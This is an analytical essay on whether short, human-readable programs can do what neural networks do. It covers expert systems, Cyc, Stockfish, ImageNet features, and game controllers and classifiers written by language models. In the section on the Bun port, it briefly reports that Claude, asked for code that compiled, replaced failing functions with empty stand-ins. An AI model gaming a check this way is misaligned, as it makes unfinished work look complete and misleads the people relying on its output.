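Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers as sets of about 90 components, and orders often left out something the machine needed. Starting in 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later called XCON, a program that completed each order and drew a plan for the technicians. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), three earlier attempts had failed, at least partly because conventional code made it hard to see how the pieces interacted and to add new knowledge.

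McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that after five or six days of tuition and repeated reading of two manuals, he wrote fewer than 200 rules about VAX systems, which handled the simplest orders. For four months experts pointed out mistakes, and he changed the offending rule or split it in two. The domain knowledge almost tripled. In late 1979 six experts spent an hour or two on each of 50 test orders and found 12 pieces of incorrect knowledge. After McDermott corrected them, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly. By June 1980 it had 772 rules. One rule in the later system finds a disk drive that needs two controllers, checks that two suitable ones are free, and assigns the drive to both.

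XCON kept growing after it looked nearly finished, and by 1986 it had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. Bobrow and colleagues report that of the 2,500 or so new rules, about 35% covered new types of computer, about 15% covered new duties such as laying out cables, and somewhat less than 40% made major refinements to the existing knowledge. The first two groups don't show much about how many rules the original task needed, because they were added as the task grew. The refinements came to as many as 1,000 rules, more than the entire prototype contained. Digital had learned very little from the successful test on 50 orders about how long the program would have to become.

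The 1986 version of XCON configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 machines, and Digital thought it well worth the high cost of maintenance. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. It performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

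Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a similar system at AT&T, add in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. The XCON team divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Whether such a division can make any long program readable is a broader question. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, which suggests that the frequent changes came from the business rather than from the use of rules.

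XCON therefore shows more about premise 3 than about premise 1. McDermott's two sample rules are about 550 characters each in English. At that length, 6,200 rules would be about as long as *War and Peace*, which a person can read. But anyone adding a rule to XCON also had to work out whether it would change what the system did elsewhere. Even in 1980, configuring one order took over 1,000 rule firings on average, and a rule could typically follow any of three others.

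Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, blames such maintenance problems on developers' mistaken assumption that a long analysis at the start would give them a complete model of the expert's knowledge. Ripple Down Rules systems are built without that assumption. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert adds an exception to the rule responsible, and the system stores the case to record why the exception was added. This makes the system easier to maintain, but it gives no reason to expect that the list of exceptions will end.

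### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that programs like MYCIN were brittle because they lacked common sense. A system that included the fact that men don't get pregnant would have flagged McCarthy's sample. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge in formal logic, beginning with facts like "trees are plants". He expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn the rest by reading.

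By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million assertions about 1.5 million terms, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years to build. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold some applications, including one that helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find suitable patients for their studies. But Cyc never learned to read well enough to take over the work of adding assertions from its authors, and it never became a leading system for general language use.

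In defence of Cyc, Lenat argued that writers leave out common sense because readers already have it, so a machine can't learn it from text. Large language models have weakened that argument by learning a great deal of common sense from text. Shortly before he died, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which puts more weight on trust. Cyc can back an answer with a chain of explicit steps that people can check, which language models can't reliably do, and the paper proposes combining the two.

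Cyc is roughly 190 megabytes long before compression. Picking one of its 1.5 million terms takes about 20 bits, so its 24.5 million assertions take about 1.5 billion bits if each links three terms. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, a network of 8 billion parameters can hold about 2 gigabytes of facts, ten times as much. At Cyc's average rate, people would need about 10,000 person-years to write 2 gigabytes of assertions. This would be expensive, but large software companies employ more than 10,000 programmers.

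Cost is therefore only a partial explanation. The estimate assumes that another 200 million assertions would contain what Cyc lacked, and nobody knows whether they would. A person who knows what "muddy" means also knows how much mud makes a tire stop looking black, and it's hard to see which assertions would contain that knowledge.

### Grammar and translation

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult knows only about 700 bits of English syntax, which suggests that a program for grammar could be short. The English Resource Grammar, which Dan Flickinger and colleagues have been writing since the 1990s, has a couple of hundred rules, but its lexicon has tens of thousands of words, each with a detailed entry on how it combines with others.

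In 2004 Timothy Baldwin and colleagues ran the grammar on sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of spoken and written English. Only about a third of the sentences contained only words in its lexicon. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57% of these, and 83% of the sentences it analysed got a correct one, so it correctly analysed just under half of the sentences it had the vocabulary for. Missing constructions and missing information about words each accounted for around 40% of the failures. Later versions guess the grammatical properties of unknown words and find an analysis for over 80% of sentences in many kinds of edited text.

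The grammar is also not entirely hand-written. A long sentence can have thousands of grammatical analyses, most of them absurd, and a statistical model trained on examples picks the most likely one. The output describes the sentence's structure and sketches its meaning, but producing a reply would take much more work.

Translation allows a direct comparison of rules and data. Systran's programs used hand-written dictionaries and rules, while statistical systems counted how people had translated short phrases in millions of sentence pairs. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 for Arabic to English and Systran scored 0.11 on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases match those in human translations of the same text. In 2007 Google replaced Systran's software, which its public website had been using for most languages,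 with its own.

But BLEU scores exaggerated the statistical systems' lead. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues compared a rule-based Systran program with statistical ones on French debates from the European Parliament. Systran had the lower BLEU score, but human judges rated its translations more highly. Rule-based systems were therefore closer to the statistical systems of the time than the 2005 scores suggest. Neural networks have since surpassed both.

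In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira noted that even an incomplete grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages, and suspected that language will never have a theory as elegant as those of physics. In their experience, simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They also warned against discarding rare events, because events that are individually rare on the web are common when taken together. Lillicrap and Kording suspected the same kind of heavy tail in Go. Google's published counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from about a trillion words of text, show that English has a long tail of phrases, though not that a program needs a separate entry for each.

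### Features for photographs

Hardly anyone got far with a hand-written recogniser of everyday objects. One of the more ambitious attempts was ACRONYM, which Rodney Brooks wrote around 1980. Its user described an object as an assembly of simple solids with limits on their sizes and angles, and the program looked for outlines that such an assembly could produce. It found airliners in aerial photographs of an airport. The method suits airliners, which are rigid and built to a specified shape, better than it suits something like a palm tree in the wind.

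By the 2000s researchers had settled on a compromise, designing features by hand and using a learning algorithm to interpret them. The best-known hand-designed feature is SIFT, by David Lowe. It finds distinctive points in a picture and divides the area around each into 16 squares. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per point. These numbers stay much the same when the object is turned or moved farther away.

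An entry in the ImageNet competition could make five guesses for each picture. The best entry built on hand-designed features missed 28% of the pictures in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, which learned its own features, missed about 15%, while the runner-up with hand-designed features again missed 26%. By 2015 the best networks missed fewer than 4%.

The older systems also learned everything specific to particular categories, so that gap of 11 points, often cited as a defeat for hand-written vision, was between two ways of learning. The 2011 winner described each picture with about half a million numbers and learned a weight for each number in each category. For 1,000 categories that makes around 500 million weights, about eight times as many as AlexNet had. The hand-written part was short and general, but with its weights included the whole system was longer than AlexNet. No program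 without learned content took part in the contest at a competitive level.

### NetHack and Stockfish

Hand-written programs did better where a game supplies the symbols. NetHack, a computer game from 1987, generates a new dungeon for the player to explore each time. It has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects with obscure interactions, a game can last tens of thousands of turns, and death is final. The screen shows everything as text characters, so a program can identify a dragon by reading a "D".

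The three best entries in the 2021 NetHack Challenge were all hand-written. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score about three times that of the best neural network. It is thousands of lines of Python that arrange strategies by priority, such as fighting when a monster is close, eating when hungry and otherwise exploring. Neural networks later trained on records of over 100,000 of AutoAscend's games still played worse than it did.

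Learned agents have narrowed the gap. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network that averaged over 10,000 points in NetHack with one type of character, about double the previous best for a network. General language models started far behind. In the first results from BALROG, a game benchmark for these models presented in 2025, the best model got only about 1.5% of the way through NetHack by the benchmark's own measure. Those models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026.

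AutoAscend's victory shows that learned systems don't always win, but it doesn't refute premise 1. Experienced players can finish NetHack, and no 2021 entry came close, so even the winning program fell far short of skilled human play. NetHack is also only mildly open-ended as a control task, since its source code lists every kind of object the player can meet.

The chess program Stockfish provides the cleanest measurement of how useful hand-written judgement was. A practical chess program needs a function that estimates how good each position in its search is. For years volunteers refined Stockfish's function by hand, adding terms for things like king safety and isolated pawns. They tested changes in thousands of games on donated computers and used a program to tune many of the numbers. The function ran to a few thousand lines, or around 100 kilobytes. With this function, Stockfish was already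 far stronger than any human player.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a network of about 10 million parameters, roughly 20 megabytes, designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. With the search essentially unchanged, Stockfish gained about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring 64% against the old version. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written function, which made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code but by then contributed about 2 Elo points.

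An evaluation function about 200 times as long improved the score from 50% to 64%. In terms of the structure function, most of the strength came from the first 100 kilobytes and the search, and the last part took far more bytes. But 20 megabytes is the size of the first network that worked, and nobody had tried hard to shorten it. The network had also learned largely from positions that Stockfish had scored with its hand-written function after a search. It could therefore estimate quickly some of what the old program could work out only by looking ahead, and a short program with more time could work out the same things.

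### Were people good at looking?

One explanation for the failures is that experts can't say what they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and his examples include recognising a face without being able to say how. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that beginners follow rules while experts see what to do in a situation, so an interviewer who asks an expert for rules gets a beginner's rules. MYCIN's builders ran into this problem in practice. They called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck and failed to remove the need for engineers to translate between expert and program.

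Tacit knowledge can still be short to write down, however. Polanyi's other famous example is riding a bicycle. To stay upright at a given angle of imbalance, the rider has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule fits on one line, but hardly any cyclist could state it. If seeing depends on similarly short, hidden rules, interviews would have missed them. So tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt the old search for programs, but we can't infer from it how long the shortest program is.

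Poor handling of uncertainty explains less of why hand-written systems stopped where they did. The MYCIN team admits that its attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed, and Judea Pearl and others gave researchers a sounder method in the 1980s. But MYCIN performed well with the flawed method, and its experts needed only four or five degrees of certainty. In vision, the difficulty is the number of weak clues. MYCIN's experts couldn't supply all the probabilities and costs that a full calculation would have required for a few hundred rules. Nobody could supply them for millions of brightness patterns, so researchers had to fit the numbers to data, and the program was no longer hand-written.

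Slow computers limited the early systems. In 1979, R1 took two and a half minutes of processor time per order. By 2012 slow hardware was largely no longer an explanation, yet systems using hand-designed features still levelled off at about 26% error on ImageNet. That plateau comes from only three years of one competition, though, and most researchers in the field stopped designing features after AlexNet. So few people have tried to write a better recogniser by hand since then that the absence of one is almost no evidence that it can't be done. The end of work on Stockfish's hand-written chess evaluation function is similarly weak evidence of a limit, because the function was still improving when its developers replaced it with something that improved faster.

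In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton sees one pattern across chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built in what they knew, which satisfied them and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge also got in the way, because it made the programs too complicated to benefit from more computing power.

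Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that learning had moved human ingenuity rather than removed it, since people still design a network's architecture for the problem at hand and collect and label its data. His main example was the convolutional network, the kind that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, whose designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. He also noted that networks still lacked some human abilities, such as seeing that a thing keeps its colour when the light changes, and he doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old pace.

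Sutton and Brooks disagree about how researchers should spend their time, and neither makes a claim about the shortest program. But Brooks's example, convolution, matters for premise 1 because it made networks much shorter. Suppose a layer turns a picture of 100 by 100 points into another of the same size. If every output point has its own weight for every input point, the layer needs 100 million weights. A convolution that looks at a 3-by-3 patch and uses the same weights everywhere needs nine. It can't compute everything the full layer can, but it suits photographs better. People found the regularity it relies on by thinking about how pictures arise, and there could be others nobody has noticed. Sutton's history gives some reason to expect few, since researchers looked for decades and the ones that lasted were very general.

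How much should all these failures count? Let $q$ be the chance that the search would have found a short program if one existed. If the search fails, the odds that one exists shrink to

$$\text{new odds} = (1-q) \times \text{old odds}$$

Someone who started out 50% confident that a short program exists, and thinks the search had a 90% chance of finding it if it does, should lower that confidence to 9% now that the search has failed. If the search had only a 20% chance, the confidence should fall only to 44%.

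No one can measure $q$, but it clearly varied between searches. Stockfish's volunteers had a precise score, years of steady work and automatic tests, so their failure to match the network with 100 kilobytes of readable code is fairly strong evidence that readable code of that length and speed can't match it. The search for a program that recognises everyday objects was much weaker. A few research groups tried the ideas that people could put into words, and nearly all of them used a learning algorithm to define the categories. An AI system that can write and test thousands of programs overnight doesn't depend on interviewing experts, so if it failed at the same task, a higher $q$ would be justified for its search.

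## What programs written by AI systems achieve without a network inside

AI systems that write programs have largely removed one obstacle to hand-written systems, the slow pace of human programmers. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked for 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation added about a million lines and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so his account isn't independent. But Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any official release in his copy of the coding tool Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the Rust version is already in everyday use.

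At that pace, the 5 million lines of Python that Byrnes imagined for an image classifier would take about two months and cost less than a million dollars. But the port is weak evidence on whether such Python exists. The Zig code already contained nearly every decision that the Rust code needed, so the Rust version has a short description for anyone who has the Zig one. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks. Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults, mostly where the same text means different things in the two languages. At one point, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the instructions.

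Nobody has a working Zig program for recognising palm trees that an AI system could translate. Labelled photographs can serve as the test suite, though a program can pass by memorising them.

### Count everything the program needs

Some generated programs for vision look as if they had already succeeded. In 2023 Dídac Surís and colleagues presented ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a short Python program for each question about a picture. In that style, counting palm trees takes one line:

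```python
return len(image.find("palm tree"))
```

Anyone can read this. But `find` calls a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the network does the difficult part of the task. If it mistakes an oak for a palm, a reader can't tell why from the Python. VisProg, by Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, works in much the same way. Such programs are still useful because a reader can see that the answer came from counting and can correct a mistake in the arithmetic.

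In *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), a language model writes a classification rule in English and revises it after seeing its mistakes. A model then applies the rule to each new case. For pictures of handwritten 4s and 9s, the final rule depends on which digit appears in the picture. This rule fits in a sentence, but the model that applied it has 76 billion parameters, or 152 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

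A simple test exposes the trick. Copy the program to a computer that has only an operating system and a general-purpose programming language, with no internet connection, and add whatever else it needs until it works. Its description length is the total:

$$B = |\text{program}| + |\text{networks it calls}| + |\text{data files}| + |\text{task-specific libraries}|$$

General libraries, such as those for sorting or matrix arithmetic, don't count toward a program's length, but a library that detects palm trees counts in full. This rule prevents the abuse that Vergara-Browne and colleagues warn about.

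The language model that wrote the program doesn't count either if the program runs without it, because whatever the model contributed must then be in the program's text.

If the task starts from pixels, the code that turns them into a list of objects is also part of the program.

### Digits and clothes

An early attempt to replace an image network with something more readable came from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Their tree sorts pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 points, through a series of left-or-right decisions. At each branching point $i$, the tree multiplies the picture's 784 brightness values $\mathbf{x}$ by 784 learned numbers $\mathbf{w}_i$ and adds another learned number $b_i$. The result determines the probability of going right:

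$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After eight decisions the picture reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed probability for each digit. Unlike a network, the tree has no layers of features built on other features.

The tree got at most 94.45% of the test pictures right when trained on the labels alone. Frosst and Hinton then trained it on a mixture of the labels and the predictions of a convolutional network, a technique called distillation. The predictions contain more information than the labels, such as that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8. This raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%, but it still made about four times as many mistakes as the network, which reached 99.21%.

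It isn't short, either. A tree of depth eight has 255 branching points and therefore about 200,000 learned numbers, which take up 800 kilobytes at 32 bits each. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, classifies about 99% of these digits correctly with 60,000 parameters.

The tree gives a shorter explanation of each answer. A reader can follow one picture through eight decisions and view the 784 numbers behind each decision as an image. In a smaller tree, one of these images shows the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The images are readable for digits because each number corresponds to a point in the picture. Frosst and Hinton also tried the method on capital letters described by numerical measurements, where the tree reached 81.0% accuracy and its teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%.

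*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) replaces the learned filters with code. Before each split in a decision tree, a language model writes Python functions that measure features of the image that might help separate the examples there. The model received only the names of the classes, such as "digit 0" or "T-shirt", so it had to rely on what it had learned elsewhere about how they look. The finished classifier doesn't call a network. On handwritten digits and small greyscale images of clothes, the best versions were about as accurate as two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2.

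These results don't mean that a few Python functions can generally replace ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The paper describes both datasets as sanity checks and notes that random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, come close to the networks using only raw pixels. Almost any method passes such a test, so it can't be used to measure how many bits vision needs. Each digit is also centred, upright and alone in a tiny picture. No published program of this kind seems to come near the best networks on ImageNet.

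### Rules for the next word

Rules do fairly well at sorting texts into categories, which is easier than producing text. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, build a rule set by repeatedly asking a coding model for the next rule, showing it a sample of labelled examples each time. The resulting classifiers beat those of other rule-learning methods by large margins on text and were competitive with the best of them on tabular data. These comparisons are among rule learners, so they don't measure how far rules fall short of the best networks.

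For language in general, the closest thing to a test is a study of how well simple statistics can imitate a language model. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He then tried to match its predictions of the next token with rules based on counting. To predict what follows "the tired dog", one rule looks up how often each word follows that exact phrase in the training stories. Another ignores "tired", and a third allows any word in its place:

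$$R(\text{slept}) = \frac{\#\{\text{the} * \text{dog slept}\}}{\#\{\text{the} * \text{dog} *\}}$$

where $\#$ counts occurrences and $*$ stands for any word. Each rule therefore keeps, drops or blanks out each of the last seven tokens. This gives 610 different rules. (The paper says 378, but its own counts for shorter contexts, 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233, continue to 610.)

The best-fitting rule and the transformer had the same top prediction for 79% of the tokens in unseen stories. With a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. But Nguyen picks the best-fitting rule separately for each token, after looking at the transformer's prediction. He says this describes the transformer without explaining it, because nothing specifies in advance which rule will fit.

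The choice of rule can hide a lot of information. Picking one of 610 rules takes up to 9 bits per token, whereas the transformer's predictions leave only about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the next token. Nguyen partly addresses this concern by showing that as the rules use more context, they better match all of the transformer's probabilities, not just its top choice. Still, a program that needs the transformer to select its rules fails the bit-counting test, because the transformer has to be counted as part of the program.

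A program that works without a network needs a fixed rule for choosing which recent tokens to use. The usual rule, called back-off, takes the longest recent sequence, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text. Back-off agreed with the transformer on 56.7% of tokens for the stories and 43.9% for Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, raising the limit from three tokens to four improved agreement by only one percentage point, and raising it to seven brought no further gain. Longer sequences are more informative, but back-off needs examples of each one, and in a heavy-tailed domain most are so rare that the training text contains few or none.

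The rules fit on a page, but the tables of counts need a row for every distinct sequence in 480 million tokens of stories. Storing the stories instead and recounting for each prediction would save space but be slow, and at 15 bits per token the stories would still take 900 megabytes before compression. The transformer takes 320 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. For Wikipedia, the text takes about 8 gigabytes and the larger transformer takes 2.8. The readable version is therefore larger than the network, and its predictions differ from the network's nearly half the time or more. Nguyen adds that current language models go well beyond such rules, since counting short phrases will not produce a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

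### Programs that play games

Games have produced the best results for programs without networks. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues presented VIPER, which distils a game-playing network into a decision tree. VIPER trains the tree on the moves the network would have made in the situations the tree reaches as it plays, with more weight on situations where a wrong move would do more harm. In the Atari game Pong, a tree of several hundred nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, but the tree received a handful of numbers, such as the positions of the ball and the paddles, whereas the network worked from the screen. In 2024 Hector Kohler and colleagues wrote such trees out as compact Python programs. They found that the programs matched the original networks on a range of control tasks and that people could edit them to correct unwanted behaviour.

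Coding models can use experience to write a program that has no network inside. *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote a program to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock down a wall. Successive versions scored 387, 507, 839 and finally 864, the highest score possible. DeepMind's MuZero, which combines a network with search, also reached 864. The person running Codex maintained a collection of game environments and at first only wanted a way to test them that took little computation and didn't require running a network each time.

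The same work produced a Python controller for Ant, a simulated four-legged body that earns points by moving forward. The controller began with a rhythmic gait, later added planning a few steps ahead, and passed 6,000 points, in the usual range for trained networks. Here too, the input makes the task easier, because the simulator supplies joint angles and speeds as numbers. Planning also requires a model of how the body moves, and that model counts toward the program's length.

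*Code to Control* (2026) tested controllers written by a language model on six Atari games. On all six, they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. After orders of magnitude more training, the networks overtook them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Writing all the controllers took 120 calls to the language model and 487,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes of text, so the finished programs must be far smaller than that.

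Text games require no vision. *AutoHarness* (2026) had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a complete Python player for each of 16 one-player games and revise it up to 256 times. The players ran without any model, and they did better than GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. They cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. The same method was much less suited to two-player games, which often require a search through the opponent's replies.

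### From Pong to Montezuma's Revenge

Programs can also model the game instead of choosing moves directly. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented WorldCoder, in which a language model writes one Python program that predicts what each action will do. A planner then tries out sequences of actions in this program and picks the most promising one. This worked in simple grid worlds, and in *PoE-World* (2025) Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues tried to extend it to games with continuous movement.

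Their language model writes hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system treats each program $i$ as an expert that gives probabilities $p_i$ for the next state of the game, and multiplies the opinions together:

$$p(\text{next state}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next state})^{\theta_i}$$

An expert that doesn't cover an object assigns equal probability to every possibility for it, so it doesn't affect the combined prediction for that object. The system fits the weights $\theta_i$ so that the combined predictions match recorded play, and deletes experts with weights near zero. It learns from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, followed by up to 3,000 steps that it takes itself.

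A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to fetch a key worth 100 points. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also made a variant of each game, with three balls and three opponents in Pong and a new map in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
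| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO network, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO network, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

More complex games needed more code. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 and represented ladders and platforms correctly. Even the longer program predicted the whole next state correctly in only 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's. In a separate count, the planner fetched the key in 5 of 9 attempts on the original map and 4 of 9 on the new one.

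Collecting one key is also a small part of the game. Human testers have scored over 4,000 points, and networks trained with better exploration methods than PPO's have scored tens of thousands.

PoE-World relies on a separate program, OCAtari, to turn each frame of the game into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Because OCAtari was unreliable, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. The bit-counting test has to include that code, but it adds fairly little because a skull in an Atari game looks nearly the same every time. Code to detect skulls or palm trees in photographs would add much more.

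A more basic reason to be careful with Atari is that each game is itself a short program. The original cartridge for Breakout held 2 kilobytes and the one for Montezuma's Revenge 8, and the simulated console needed to run them is the same for every game. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore known to have a short, perfect model. At about 40 characters per line, PoE-World's 4,000 lines take up 160 kilobytes, 20 times the size of the cartridge, and they are still wrong most of the time. This is a good result with so little play to learn from, and the experiment didn't aim for the shortest program. But success on Atari can't count against premise 1 in an open world, where no cartridge shows that a short program exists.

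Generated programs tend to depend more on a network while they run when the world they act in is richer. Minecraft is a game in which players dig, build and craft in a nearly endless landscape. Voyager, presented by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues in 2023, plays it with a growing library of short JavaScript programs for skills such as making a pickaxe. Each program is easy to read, but GPT-4 proposes the goals and writes or selects the skills during play, and an interface supplies the names of nearby blocks. Most of the information needed to play is therefore outside the library.

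### Tasks with a known short program

When a task has a short program, automated methods can sometimes recover it from a trained network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024) tried this on 62 small tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last two entries. For each task, they trained the smallest recurrent network that did it perfectly. A recurrent network processes the list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, called its hidden state, as memory.

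For binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. Once the method has matched clusters to bits or whole numbers, it can write the network as a lookup table, search for the simplest formula that reproduces the table, and print the result as Python.

Michaud and colleagues' method succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which received example inputs and outputs but no network, solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, so GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that the method missed, and both failed on 19.

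Michaud and colleagues listed by hand tasks that a recurrent network could solve in principle, then dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. The remaining 62 therefore all suited the method, and in most of the 30 failures a short program existed but the method didn't find it. Failure to extract code from an image network would be even weaker evidence that no short program for vision exists.

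In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), GPT-5 had only examples to work from, 100 numbers of 100 digits each, labelled according to a hidden rule. It first tried rules about last digits and sums of digits, then division and remainders, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method of checking whether a number is prime. That program takes a dozen or so lines and works on numbers far outside the examples. It is also in textbooks, so the model only had to recognise which known program the labels came from, which it could not do for a task like recognising palm trees, where no comparable program has been published.

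### How hard have the machines looked?

A single failed search for a program is weak evidence that a task needs a network. On Breakout, the controllers in *Code to Control* scored lower than well-trained networks, but in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex wrote a program that reached the maximum score.

Coding models do not search especially thoroughly, either. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares Codex, running GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, with a plain search that builds programs from small pieces and tests them one after another. The plain search ran on a laptop without a language model and clearly beat Codex, which tested only about 540 programs per game on average. When asked what had gone wrong, Codex usually answered that it had taken too narrow a view of the task and explored too little. The best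 results came from having Codex write the overall structure and the plain search fill in the missing parts.

When a network is trained, the training program can calculate which way to shift each parameter to improve the result. No such calculation exists for a line of Python, so one has to change it, run the program and see whether the score improves. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) partly makes up for this with written feedback from a language model, and reports Atari programs competitive with trained networks after much less practice. Written feedback can suggest a better way to aim at a ball, but it is harder to see how it would set the weights of the many weak clues that distinguish two species of palm.

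The amount of code AI systems can write is no longer the obstacle. Claude produced 690 million tokens, or nearly 3 gigabytes of text, while translating Bun. That is enough for more than 5,000 different programs as long as SqueezeNet, which takes up half a megabyte. But the published attempts to classify images with generated code have used digits and small pictures of clothes, and no one seems to have used that many tokens on photographs. Until someone does, the chance $q$ that the automated search would have found a short recogniser if one existed is probably closer to 20% than to 90%.

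## Whether a long program can be read in parts

Suppose an AI system wrote a good image recogniser with no network inside, and the program ran to the 5 million lines of Python that Byrnes imagined. According to premise 3 of the argument about length, people can't read an artifact that long. Whether that is true depends on how closely reading effort follows length, and on whether someone with one question can safely skip most of the text. People do find what they need in a dictionary or a country's tax law without reading either from beginning to end.

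### Pages and hours

A printed page holds about 3,000 characters of one byte each. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, which would fill 500 pages if every bit carried information. Ordinary prose carries only about one bit per character, so the same knowledge would take 4,000 pages. At 30 pages an hour, one person could read them in a little over three working weeks.

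Lillicrap and Kording gave 100,000 parameters as a practical minimum for ImageNet networks. At one byte per parameter, these fill only 33 pages. A reader could read them in about an hour but would learn nothing about how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

According to Morris and colleagues, a language model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 28.8 billion bits. That much information would fill 9.6 million pages of prose, which a thousand people could read in eight weeks. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to turn the parameters into prose.

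A program that is too long for one person to read can still be short enough for an institution. Code takes longer to read than prose. At 200 lines an hour, twice the rate in the earlier estimate, one person would need 25,000 hours, or 12.5 years of full-time work, to read Byrnes's 5 million lines. A team of 100 would need about six weeks.

But this leaves out the program's million nonsense variable names. If it takes six minutes to work out what one name stands for, the names add 100,000 hours, four times as long as the reading itself. Each of the 100 readers would also know only 50,000 lines. Together they would understand the program only if each could sum up those lines in a few sentences that the other 99 could rely on.

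### Short files that nobody can read

Some AI safety researchers think that to understand a system is to compress it, meaning to describe it in fewer bits. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* reports an objection from a user called jake_mendel. Zipping a network's weights shrinks them, probably by more than any current method of interpreting them, yet nobody would say that this explains the network. One commenter suspects that ZIP saves space mainly because the usual number format wastes bits on values that follow a bell curve, as most weights roughly do. If so, a file of random numbers drawn from the same bell curve would shrink about as much.

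A dictionary is long but readable because a reader can look up one entry without reading the rest. A zipped dictionary is much shorter, but ZIP replaces repeated phrases with references to earlier text, so a computer has to decode some of that text to recover one entry.

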